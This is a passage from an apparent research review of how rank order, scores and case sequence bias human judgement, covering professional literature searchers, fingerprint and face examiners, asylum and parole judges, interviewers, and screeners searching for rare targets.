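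Lawyers and recruiters rated ranking higher than healthcare specialists did. A recruiter needs enough good candidates for a shortlist and can stop after finding them. Recruiters said their ideal number of results was 33, close to the 30 they examined. Healthcare specialists wanted 100 but examined 175 (Russell-Rose and Chamberlain, 2017, *Expert Search Strategies*). This fits the idea that healthcare specialists keep reading out of duty, although they may have wanted searches to return fewer irrelevant documents.

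How many results professionals examine also depends on the task. A patent searcher trying to show that a patent is invalid may need only one earlier document that describes the same invention. Russell-Rose and colleagues suggest this is one reason patent searchers examined fewer results than healthcare specialists did.

Even thorough searchers don't necessarily start at the top. When asked how they approached a set of results, 54% of healthcare specialists and 56% of recruiters said they began with the one that looked most relevant, while 23% of the healthcare specialists said they began with the first. Without eye-tracking or logs, we can't tell how often the result that looked most relevant was also the first.

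### What people click on PubMed

In logs from PubMed, a free database of medical research, users stayed much closer to the top of the results than in the healthcare survey. About two thirds of PubMed's users are health professionals and scientists, according to figures cited in *Analysis of PubMed User Sessions Using a Full-Day PubMed Query Log* (Yoo and Mosa, 2015). *Best Match* (Fiorini, Canese and colleagues, 2018) found that over 80% of clicks were on the first page of results, which normally held 20 articles. At the time, PubMed listed the newest articles first by default.

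In spring 2017, Fiorini and colleagues also compared this newest-first order with two relevance rankings. They logged about 134 million searches with the newest-first order and 2.5 million with Best Match, a new machine-learning ranking. The table shows the share of searches in which the user clicked at least one of the top results.

| Order | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
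| Newest first | 20% | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Best Match | 28% | 32% | 36% | 39% |

When the newest articles came first, roughly 60% of searches with a click in the top 20 included a click in the top three, compared with roughly 70% under Best Match. People therefore clicked mostly near the top even when the list wasn't sorted by relevance. This suggests that much of this pattern occurs because people read down the list and stop, rather than because they trust its order.

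That inference is rough, because some people want the newest article, and date order is a good ranking for them. Others search for a particular paper and get only two or three results, all necessarily near the top. People who chose a relevance ranking may also have had different needs from those who kept the default.

The logs don't contradict the healthcare survey, because few PubMed searches are likely to be for exhaustive reviews. In *Analysis of queries sent to PubMed at the point of care*, Hoogendam, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2008) studied hospital doctors with questions about their patients. Such doctors have little time and need only a few relevant articles. A librarian preparing a clinical guideline may be as expert and use the same database, but has a reason to read 175 results.

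Yoo and Mosa looked for signs of search skill in a full day of PubMed logs, which they divided into 742,602 sessions. Sessions that used specialist functions, such as the database's standard subject headings, tended to have fewer queries. They assumed that short sessions were successful, though some people may have given up. They counted queries, so their study can't show whether skilled users read further down each list.

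### When software starts to rank or summarise

PubMed made Best Match its default order in 2020. In *Artificial intelligence behind the scenes*, Kiester and Turp (2022), both university librarians, worry about the effect on clinicians, who often don't look past the first few results. They note that in some searches the top ten included articles well over ten years old. A clinician who used to see the newest studies first might now miss one that overturned an older finding.

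Best Match also learned from users' clicks. Fiorini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct those clicks for position, though they were experimenting with ways to do so. A high ranking could therefore help an article stay high, as in the inverted music chart.

Newer AI tools could change professional searching more than a new ranking does. In a survey reported by SecurityBrief UK, investigators in financial and professional services said the amount of material slowed their casework, which was increasing demand for automated ways to manage and interpret it. The survey is evidence that investigators want help, but it doesn't show how automated tools change what they read.

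An AI assistant that reads 400 documents and summarises them might bring a useful document at rank 300 to a searcher's attention. It might also lead the searcher to read only the summary. The surveys of the four professions date from 2010 to 2017, before such assistants were in common use, so their figures may no longer describe how these professionals work.

### Does expertise weaken the effect of rank?

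Logs from the open web suggest that experts search differently from other people. White, Dumais and Teevan used long-term search logs to compare experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (2009). According to *Investigating People* (McKeown, Maxwell and colleagues, 2014), this and related work found that experts in a subject visited a wider range of sites and preferred more technical ones. A study by White and Morris found that people skilled at searching clicked lower-ranked results but viewed fewer documents.

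These differences may arise because experts want pages that are ranked lower, rather than because they trust the ranking less. A doctor and a patient who search for the same disease want different pages. If a search engine puts pages for patients first, the doctor has to go further down to find a clinical one. Researchers can't separate these two explanations using logs of ordinary searches.

A better test gives everyone the same task. In *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome*, Kiseleva, Montes García and colleagues (2015) asked 29 people with programming experience to find answers to questions about Java and JavaScript. Participants first took a ten-question test on each language. For each search question, they then saw ten results in random order and submitted the page they thought gave the answer.

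Participants with high and low test scores both favoured results near the top, but high scorers did so less and found more correct answers. Knowledge of the subject therefore seems to have weakened position bias. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers tested each group's choices against an even spread across the ten ranks, not against the other group's choices.

Everyone saw the same random order for a given question. Some ranks did unusually well because popular question-and-answer sites happened to appear there, and 20 questions were too few for these coincidences to average out fully.

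Participants could have favored the top results without trusting the ranking, if they sensibly stopped at the first correct one. On average, five of the ten results supported a correct answer. If exactly five do and their order is random, someone who reads from the top and judges each result correctly will find a correct one within the first three 92% of the time. The experts who went further down the list may have been looking for a better answer than the first adequate one.

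Knowing how a search engine works is a different kind of expertise. In *Misplaced trust?*, Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) asked 2,012 German internet users how much they trusted Google. They then showed them images of Google's results pages and asked them to mark the advertisements and the ordinary results that website owners could influence by designing their pages to rank well.

People who trusted Google less were better at both tasks, but the correlations were only between 0.04 and 0.20. Even at 0.20, the two measures share only about 4% of their variation. The survey can't show whether knowledge reduces trust or distrust leads people to learn more. It also measured trust in Google as a source of information, and a person might distrust Google in general but still assume that its first result is better than its fifth.

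### Training, task and the penalty for a miss

Professionals might read further because of their training, because the task requires more documents, or because missing one would have serious consequences. Comparing professions can't separate these explanations, because healthcare specialists have more training in search than most recruiters, carry out broader searches and face closer checks on their work.

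The programming experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of expertise, since everyone had the same questions and nobody faced a penalty. It suggests that expertise modestly affects which ranks people choose, but it concerns subject knowledge more than search training.

The healthcare survey offers some evidence that the task affects how many results searchers examine. Respondents reported how many results they examined in their smallest, average and largest searches, and the medians were 10, 175 and 850. The same people, with the same training, reported examining about 85 times as many results in their largest searches as in their smallest. By comparison, the typical healthcare specialist examined about eight times as many as the typical lawyer. Comparing extremes exaggerates how much people's searches usually vary, but training alone clearly can't explain an 85-fold difference.

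The effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of the penalty for a mistake. A librarian's largest searches are probably also the ones in which a missed study would do most harm. Bad legal research can seriously harm a client, yet lawyers reported examining the fewest results. Perhaps a lawyer usually needs only a few current and reliable authorities, so the greater danger is relying on a case that a later court has overruled. Russell-Rose and colleagues also note that lawyers face fewer rules about how they search. A penalty may encourage deep reading only when reading further would prevent the mistake, or when someone will check how far the searcher went.

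Formal checks aren't always necessary for a thorough search, though. McKeown and colleagues interviewed an executive and two investigators at a company that uses public information on the web to investigate people for its clients. The company didn't require a record of every query or page. Even so, an investigator who was finding nothing would keep searching until a rough limit of eight hours, to be thorough.

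One of the two investigators reported looking at tens of results per query and preferring to try new queries. The other reported starting with about 15 pages of results and continuing through hundreds of results if those pages held nothing relevant. Both had spent 30 years in the police and did the same job for the same company. These are self-reports from only two people, but they suggest that personal habit can matter a great deal even when training, task and penalty are similar.

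An experiment could isolate the effect of the penalty by giving trained searchers the same task and telling a random half that a colleague would look for documents they had missed. If searchers' habits vary as much as these two investigators' did, the experiment would need many searchers or would have to test each one under both conditions.

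## Fingerprint and face examiners who work from ranked candidates

The order of a candidate list affects trained fingerprint examiners, even though they compare prints in detail and record formal decisions. In the main experiment on this effect, their chance of missing a matching print depended on its position in the list, and their false identifications clustered at the top. The evidence on faces is more limited, because most recent experiments used untrained people and few varied rank alone.

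### How a search produces candidates

Police use an automated fingerprint identification system, or AFIS, to find the source of a print left at a crime scene. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the steps. An examiner first decides whether the print is good enough to search. The examiner or the software then marks its features, such as the points where a ridge ends or splits. The system looks for similar patterns among the fingerprints on file and returns the closest candidates, ranked by similarity. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with the top candidates, typically 10 to 20, and decides whether any came from the same finger. If none did, the examiner can mark the features differently and search again.

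Many candidate lists don't contain the right print, because the person is not on file or the software ranked the print too low. In blind tests at one crime laboratory, the correct source appeared in the top ten only 41.7% of the time, according to CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics. *Latent print comparison and examiner conclusions*, a study of one laboratory's casework, found that 22% of searches led to a potential identification.

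When a search succeeds, the match is usually the first candidate. Gibb and Riemen worry that if 95% of matches are at rank 1, examiners will pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. Examiners already miss matches far more often than they declare false ones. In a study that Gibb and Riemen cite, examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching prints and wrongly identified 0.1% of non-matching ones.

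### Moving the matching print

*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether rank affects these errors. As part of their normal casework, 23 examiners received 3,680 candidate lists, an average of 160 each. Each list required 15 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

Only some lists contained the matching print, and in those the researchers put it first, last or near one end.

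The position of the matching print affected both false exclusions (deciding that the print came from someone else) and false inconclusives (deciding that the comparison can't settle the matter). *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) reports that position mattered especially when comparison times were short. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and identified it more often, whether or not it was the right one.

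Examiners were more likely to make false identifications at the top of the list, and they made them even when the correct match was further down. Such a mistake can implicate the wrong person and give the examiner a reason to stop looking for the right one.

The similarity scores of the matching prints had no effect. This is a little surprising if examiners were deferring to the software, because scores, unlike ranks, show how far the first candidate is ahead of the second. Perhaps examiners worked hardest on the first few candidates because they usually find matches there, and paid little attention to the scores.

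### Less effort or a lower standard

The missed matches could come from examiners looking less carefully at lower candidates. *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data* (Busey, Heise and colleagues, 2021) recorded the gaze of 121 examiners during 1,444 difficult comparisons. When examiners failed to identify a print that most others identified, they had typically spent less time on it and looked at fewer regions. The study didn't vary rank, and some examiners may have stopped early because the prints already looked different to them. Still, the results suggest that a low rank could lead to misses if examiners spend less time on low-ranked prints.

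Extra effort at the top doesn't explain the false identifications there as easily, since a longer look should help an examiner notice differences. Examiners may have accepted weaker evidence for a candidate they expected to match, which would be trust bias. But wrong prints near the top are also the ones that most resemble the right print, so they would attract more mistakes even if examiners didn't know their rank.

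False matches can be harder to spot when the faces look more alike. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each, one pair at a time and in random order. In nine of the pairs, a commercial algorithm had wrongly matched two different people. The volunteers saw no scores or ranks, but they were worse at spotting the errors that the algorithm had scored as most similar.

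The fingerprint result may have the same problem, depending on how the researchers arranged the other candidates. In their summary of the experiment, Dror and colleagues mention moving only the matching print, which would leave the most similar wrong prints near the top. Stewart and Kukucka describe the whole list as randomized, which would spread those prints evenly. The finding about missed matches doesn't have this problem, because the researchers chose where each matching print went.

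### How close this is to a reordered results page

Of the experiments on professionals, this one is most like those that secretly reordered search results, especially Guan and Cutrell's, which moved only the best result. It also has the advantage that its participants were trained people doing their normal work.

A list of fingerprint candidates contains at most one correct match, whereas several web pages may answer the same question. An examiner who accepts the first plausible print may accuse an innocent person. The lists are also short enough for examiners to check every candidate.

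The most important difference is that the examiner makes a formal decision on each candidate. That requirement didn't remove the effect of rank, and it may have led examiners to hastily exclude some candidates they would otherwise have skipped. Those exclusions look the same in the file as careful ones.

The researchers also knew which print was correct, so they could directly measure how often examiners accepted right and wrong candidates at each rank. The trust formula requires estimating such rates from clicks. But the effect of rank in this experiment probably combines several influences. An examiner who works down the list reaches the last candidate after up to 14 rejections, and tiredness or the run of rejections might also affect that decision.

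The effect on ordinary casework depends on how often the true match ranks low, which the researchers controlled in the experiment. Suppose examiners miss 5% of matches at rank 1 and 15% of those lower down. If 95% of matches are at rank 1, they miss 5.5% overall, barely more than if rank had no effect. If only 60% are, they miss 9%. Better software makes misses caused by low rank rarer, though it may also make examiners less careful with the few matches still low on the list.

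### Lists of faces

Face-recognition software searches a database for people who resemble a photograph, and a reviewer decides whether any of the candidates is the same person. Even professionals find this hard. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested passport officers on a copy of their daily task, with real passport photographs. On average they did no better than university students, according to *Improving face identification with specialist teams*. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that specialist examiners did better, but still got only about 70% right when choosing among eight candidates.

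Argueta and colleagues also describe an experiment in which more accurate software made reviewers less accurate. The newer software found wrong faces that looked more like the right one. Reviewers chose the right face less often when the list included it and rejected the whole list less often when it didn't.

*Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition* compared lists of different lengths, including 10, 50 and 100 faces, for Australian government face examiners. With longer lists, examiners chose more wrong faces and found the right one less often. This is partly because each extra face is another chance to make a mistake. If a reviewer had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each face, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 10% for a list of 10 and 63% for a list of 100. That can't explain why examiners also missed the right face more often, but they may have given each face less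 attention. However, quick judgements were more accurate in this study, perhaps because easy comparisons take less time, so spending less time on a face doesn't necessarily mean examining it less carefully.

Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of scores. They showed 149 US adults recruited online a photograph of a robber and three possible matches, all of them the wrong person. The first, second and third candidates always had scores of 98, 90 and 84, but the faces appeared in random order. Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber's from 1 to 7, then chose one face or none. The last column covers the 110 people who chose a face.

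| Position and score | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| First, 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Second, 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Third, 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants thought a face looked more like the robber when it had a higher score, but they were no more likely to identify that person. Stewart and Kukucka attribute the difference in ratings to the scores, but the highest score always came first, so position could have caused it instead. The results also don't rule out a moderate effect on identifications, because with 110 participants, the margin of error on the share who identified each face is about 9 percentage points.

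In a second task, the same participants saw invented details about each candidate's past. Of the 84 who chose someone, 51% chose the candidate with previous convictions for similar crimes, although the researchers had assigned the convictions at random. Details about a person's past may therefore sway reviewers more than a number does. The two tasks used different faces, so this comparison is tentative.

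Position can affect visual comparisons even when the order means nothing. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers saw a page of images in random order and picked those that most resembled a reference image. They tended to favour images placed closer to the reference, perhaps because nearby images are easier to compare, but the effect was small. Similarly, some of the position effect on shoppers remained when they knew a list was random.

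Layout can also affect errors. Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, so that reviewers don't simply choose whoever looks most similar. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave untrained people lists of 50 faces, showing one, four or eight at once. Contrary to what the recommendation would suggest, when the right person was absent, people made the fewest false identifications with eight faces on the screen. The researchers also varied whether people saw similarity percentages, but they emphasise the layout results. Participants first studied the target face for five seconds and could choose whether to compare it directly with a candidate, so the task relied more on memory than an examiner's usually does.

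### Brandon Mayfield and the fourth candidate

After the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. The FBI's system returned 20 candidates. An examiner judged the fourth-ranked print a match, according to CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006). That print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Spanish police later matched the print on the bag to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI then withdrew its identification, and Mayfield went free after 14 days in custody, according to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

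Mayfield's background can't explain the first mistake, because the candidate list gave no names. The examiner told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he knew only an identification number and which finger the print came from. The US standards agency NIST does not list the software's ranking in its summary of the main causes. Those it lists include the unusual similarity of the prints, reliance on extremely small details, and circular reasoning, in which examiners used Mayfield's clear print to find features in the blurry one.

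The case is therefore weak evidence for position bias. If false identifications fell evenly across a list of 20, a fifth of them would still be in the top four. An examiner working from the top would also have rejected three higher-ranked prints before accepting Mayfield's. In the later wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan, the examiner chose the ninth of 243 faces, according to Argueta and colleagues. Both mistaken choices were fairly near the top, where the closest lookalikes are.

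The Mayfield case fits better with the danger of searching a very large database. In a passage quoted by Forensic Resources, the inspector general warned that such a search can find a confusingly similar print. Argueta and colleagues tested this danger with photo lineups, in which a witness tries to pick out a culprit from six faces. They replaced the culprit with the most similar other person that software could find among 500, 5,000 or 24,000 photographs. Larger databases led participants to choose the innocent person more often and with more confidence. Participants never saw a ranking, but the software's choice of a lookalike still influenced theirs, so a witness's choice doesn't independently confirm the software's.

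A second examiner isn't necessarily an independent check. In Mayfield's case, even an expert for the defence confirmed the false match. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before seeing a candidate, and that the FBI adopt new procedures for blind verification. These steps address circular reasoning and deference to colleagues, but they do little for a true match that the first examiner wrongly excluded at rank 12, unless someone else reviews the whole list.

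### Hiding the order

Gibb and Riemen report that Dutch police have considered removing the scores and shuffling the list before examiners see it. Stewart and Kukucka suggest the same for faces. In the fingerprint experiment, rank affected decisions but scores didn't, so hiding the scores alone would probably achieve little there.

Shuffling needn't add much work if examiners have to check every candidate anyway. Suppose each list has 15 candidates, 22% of lists contain a match, and examiners stop once they find it. If matches are always at rank 1, examiners make an average of 11.9 comparisons per list. If the order is random, finding a match takes eight comparisons on average, which raises the overall average to 13.5, an increase of about 13%. If the list of 243 faces in the Williams case were shuffled, finding a match would take 122 comparisons on average, and a reviewer with time for only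 20 faces would usually not reach it.

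## How one case affects judgement of the next in a queue

If an analyst opens reports in random order, the report ranked fifth might be the fiftieth one she reads. Its place in the sequence could then influence her judgement, apart from any effect of its rank. She may compare it with the report she has just read, she may be tired by then, or she may have stopped expecting to find anything.

Much of the evidence on these sequential effects comes from judges, loan officers and interviewers, who handled cases in an order that had little or nothing to do with quality. They had no ranking to trust, so trust bias can't explain the results.

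### Reversing after similar decisions

People tend to expect short random sequences to alternate more than such sequences actually do. After three heads in a row, many people think tails is due, although its chance is still a half. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, tested whether this error affects people who make decisions for a living. They measured whether someone who had just said yes was less likely to say yes to the next case. If cases arrive in random order and people judge them on their merits, the previous decision should make no difference after accounting for how lenient each person is.

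The study covers three sets of decisions: 150,357 rulings by US asylum judges, an experiment in which Indian loan officers judged old loan applications in batches of six, and about 1.5 million calls by baseball umpires on whether a pitch that the batter let pass was inside the strike zone. The table shows, in percentage points, how a previous yes (granting asylum, approving a loan or calling a strike) changed the chance of another.

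| Decision-makers | Overall | Where the effect was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | −0.5 | −3.3 for judges without extreme grant rates, when both cases came on the same day and were of the same legal type |
| Loan officers with no pay for accuracy | −8 | −23 for officers with moderate approval rates |
| Umpires | −0.9 | −2.1 after two strikes in a row, compared with two balls, when no swing came in between |

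Chen and colleagues convert such an effect into the share of decisions that would have gone the other way without it:

share reversed = 2 × effect × *a* × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the overall share of yes decisions. For judges who grant half of their cases, an effect of 3.3 points gives 2 × 0.033 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.7% of decisions. The estimate for the actual judges in that group was 1.6%, roughly one ruling in 60. For the loan officers with moderate approval rates it was 9%.

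Asylum judges also reacted to the order of their last two decisions. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants than after two denials, and 3.7 points less likely after a denial followed by a grant. A grant followed by a denial made no clear difference compared with two denials. Judges trying to stay within a quota would respond to how many grants they had made recently, not the order of their decisions, so a quota doesn't explain these results well.

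The effect was weaker when people had more reason to decide each case on its merits. It was 10 to 15 times larger for borderline pitches than for obvious ones. Among loan officers with moderate approval rates, it fell from 23 percentage points to 5 when their pay depended on accuracy. It was also weaker among more experienced judges and among loan officers who spent longer on the current file.

The loan experiment has a flaw in that most batches contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. After a good file, only three of the other five were good, compared with four of five after a bad file. An officer who noticed this would have been right to alternate decisions. But nobody told the officers about it, and they alternated most when their pay gave them the least reason to exploit it. Officers who judged every file on its merits would also have alternated slightly, because good and bad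 files tended to alternate. At the accuracy these officers achieved, that would account for only about half a percentage point of the 8.

### Contrast with the previous case

A case may also look worse because the one before it was strong. This contrast effect comes from comparing the two cases after seeing both, whereas someone who commits the gambler's fallacy expects the next case to be weaker before seeing it. Both effects produce much the same record of decisions.

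Contrast effects should depend on how good the previous case was, while the gambler's fallacy should depend only on whether it was approved. Chen and colleagues found that, among asylum judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no further difference once they accounted for the decision on it. They therefore favour the gambler's fallacy, but they concede that their measures of quality were imperfect and that they can't rule out contrast effects.

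Job and scholarship interviews point more towards contrast. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024) analysed 29,466 assessments for a German study grant and 8,423 from hiring at a consulting company. Grant interviewers each saw 12 candidates over two days, and company interviewers saw three in a day. Both organisations assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots roughly at random. Two other assessors rated each candidate independently, so the researchers had a measure of quality that didn't come from the interviewer.

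| Measure | Study grant | Consulting company |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a better previous candidate, as a share of the harm from being equally worse oneself | 25% | 45% |
| Fall in the chance of a yes vote when the previous candidate got one | 15% | 40% |

The previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the other candidates in the sequence did on average. The influence was stronger when the two candidates were similar, for example in gender or field of study, and weaker when there was a longer break between them. It also faded as interviewers saw more people, which may explain why it was larger at the company, where each sequence had only three candidates. Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest that interviewers compare each candidate with whichever earlier ones come to mind, and that recent and similar candidates come to mind most easily.

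Grant interviewers could revise their ratings after meeting everyone, but the effect persisted and changed who received a grant. The programme also gave interviewers information meant to counter the effect, but this didn't work. A warning alone would therefore probably not protect reviewers in a queue.

Interviewers may also judge an applicant against the scores they have already given that day. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, proposed that people who judge a few cases a day treat each day separately and try to keep its results close to what they expect overall. An interviewer who has already strongly recommended three applicants that day may then hesitate to recommend a fourth, even if all four are excellent. Data from more than 9,000 business school interviews supported this, though the effect was small. According to PsyPost's *Want to ace that interview*, when the average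 score earlier in the day was 0.75 points higher, the next applicant scored about 0.075 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5.

After researchers questioned the data in some of Gino's other papers, her co-authors described on Many Co-Authors (2023) where the data in their joint work came from. Simonsohn wrote there that Gino had passed on the interview files from the university, that he had found no sign of tampering and that he didn't plan to retract the article. He could not confirm the files with the university, which no longer had access to the old records.

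In *Lenience breeds strictness* (2021), a study of 11,281 hiring assessments, each candidate who received the lowest passing grade reduced later candidates' chance of passing by 7.7%. The researchers interpret such grades as generous and think evaluators become stricter after giving them.

Contrast could also affect the people who rate documents for relevance, whose ratings many search experiments use to evaluate rankings. If they read documents in the search engine's order, a mediocre document that follows several good ones may get a lower rating than it deserves, which would make the ranking look better than it is. Showing each rater the documents in a different random order would turn this bias into noise.

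### Tiredness and the parole judges

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of prolonged deciding builds up. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight parole judges in Israel, who heard 14 to 35 cases a day and took two food breaks.

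The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who had made many decisions chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. In an analysis that included both the number of cases and the minutes since the break, only the number of cases mattered. But the two rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

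Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in 2011 that the order of cases wasn't random. They spoke to people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers. Glöckner points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) that they didn't report whether the decline was still as steep.

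Glöckner's own objection starts with the size of the effect. A drop from 65% to 5% equals a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories jointly tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. A morning of parole hearings is presumably more tiring than a laboratory task, but the difference between the two effects is still very large.

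He then showed how a judge who never tires could produce the same pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Suppose the judge has a rough time for the break in mind and postpones any case that looks too long to finish before then. In Glöckner's simulation, when five minutes remain, only 12% of the cases that deserve a favourable ruling are short enough to start, compared with 46% of the others. Since about 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, the share among those the judge hears at that point is

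(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

The postponed cases come first after the break, so that session starts with an unusually high share of favourable rulings, even though the judge has decided every case correctly.

This explanation requires judges to guess how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. Without such guesses, the simulation no longer produced the false decline. A weaker decline, of roughly 15%, returned when Glöckner left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before.

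Two of the original researchers have since examined new data from the same parole system. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings, including those at the end of each session. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to around 30%, rather than to zero as in the first study. The drop remained when they compared only prisoners with lawyers or only those without, and they found little sign that judges' planning of session lengths was the main cause. The decline is probably real, but the first study exaggerated it.

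Parole judges in the new data were also more likely to release a prisoner if they had just released the previous one, the opposite of what asylum judges did. A run of similar decisions therefore doesn't always make the next decision more likely to differ.

Results from medicine conflict as well. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and more opioids for back pain late in the day. Those patterns could partly reflect different patients coming at different times. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested for decision fatigue in the judgements of staff at a national telephone advice service and found no evidence of it. They note that most earlier evidence comes from patterns researchers found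 in existing records without having committed to a prediction beforehand.

The evidence that fatigue affects decisions in a review queue is therefore weaker than the parole study's fame suggests. Glöckner's objection also applies directly to these queues. If reports worth pursuing take longer to process, and an analyst avoids starting a long one just before lunch, her last decisions of the morning will mostly be dismissals, however alert she is.

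### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues were the first in visual cognition to study this, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), although radiologists had raised the concern earlier. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated search of airport baggage in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

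People who rarely find a target seem to demand more evidence before they report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they make fewer correct reports and fewer false alarms, decide more quickly that nothing is there, and look at fewer of the objects in each image. The rarity of targets therefore affects both how thoroughly people examine an item and how they judge what they see.

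In many professional searches, the target is very rarely present. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity leads experts to miss cancers. Over nine months, they slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans as a single set, half of which showed cancer.

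The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in the special session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this study for a miss rate as high as 30%. The cancers were the same in both settings, so the difference can't be explained by some cancers being harder to see. But the settings differed in other ways. In the special session, the radiologists may have concentrated harder, and a false alarm would not have sent a healthy woman for more tests.

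The effect doesn't appear in every task. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices didn't miss more of the rarer kinds of lesion. The researchers suggest the task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind.

Where the effect does appear, it is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that slipping known targets into the work to keep people alert was no better at catching targets than having a second person screen everything.

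All of these tasks involve searching images. An analyst reading a report has less trouble seeing what is there and more trouble deciding what it means. The prevalence effect might still make her demand more evidence or read less of each report, but the fourfold increase in the baggage task may not apply to reports.

### Why sorting brings these effects together

In a randomly ordered queue, a true lead is as likely to come early as late, and as likely to follow a strong case as a weak one. Contrast and tiredness will cause some errors, but they won't consistently harm one kind of case. Sorting by score changes this, because the low-scoring cases then come late and follow stronger ones, and few of them are true leads.

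Suppose a queue of 100 cases contains 14 true leads. The software ranks them fairly well, so 10 are among the first 20 cases and the other 4 are scattered among the last 80. The reviewer opens every case, but her miss rate rises from 10% in the first 20 to 30% in the last 80.

| Part of the queue | True leads | Prevalence | Miss rate | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 cases | 10 | 50% | 10% | 1.0 |
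| Last 80 cases | 4 | 5% | 30% | 1.2 |

The last 80 cases contain 29% of the leads but account for 1.2 of the 2.2 expected misses, or 55%. If her miss rate had stayed at 10%, she would have been expected to miss 1.4 leads, 0.4 of them in the last 80 cases.

Those last four leads are the ones the software underrated, so a human check could add the most there, but in this example they are also where the reviewer is least reliable. Her record would also make the software look better than it is, because each lead she wrongly dismisses appears to confirm a low score.

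The effects wouldn't all push in the same direction. After 30 dismissals in a row, a reviewer who commits the gambler's fallacy may feel that a lead is due and flag one more readily. This is less likely if she knows that the queue is sorted, since she has good reason to expect another dismissal. A reviewer who keeps a daily total in mind may become stricter after flagging 10 of the first 20 cases, because she thinks she has been too generous.

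Contrast is harder to predict. Neighbouring cases in a finely sorted queue differ only slightly, but the later one is nearly always weaker, whereas in a random order the differences average out. Contrast should matter most where the scores drop sharply, because the first case below the drop follows a much stronger one.

Shuffling the queue would spread the leads evenly, at 14% throughout, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of misses. The reviewer would miss fewer than 2.2 of the 14 leads only if her miss rate at that prevalence were below about 16%. If she has time to read only 60 of the 100 cases, shuffling also leaves more leads unread, an average of 5.6 compared with about 2 in the sorted order.

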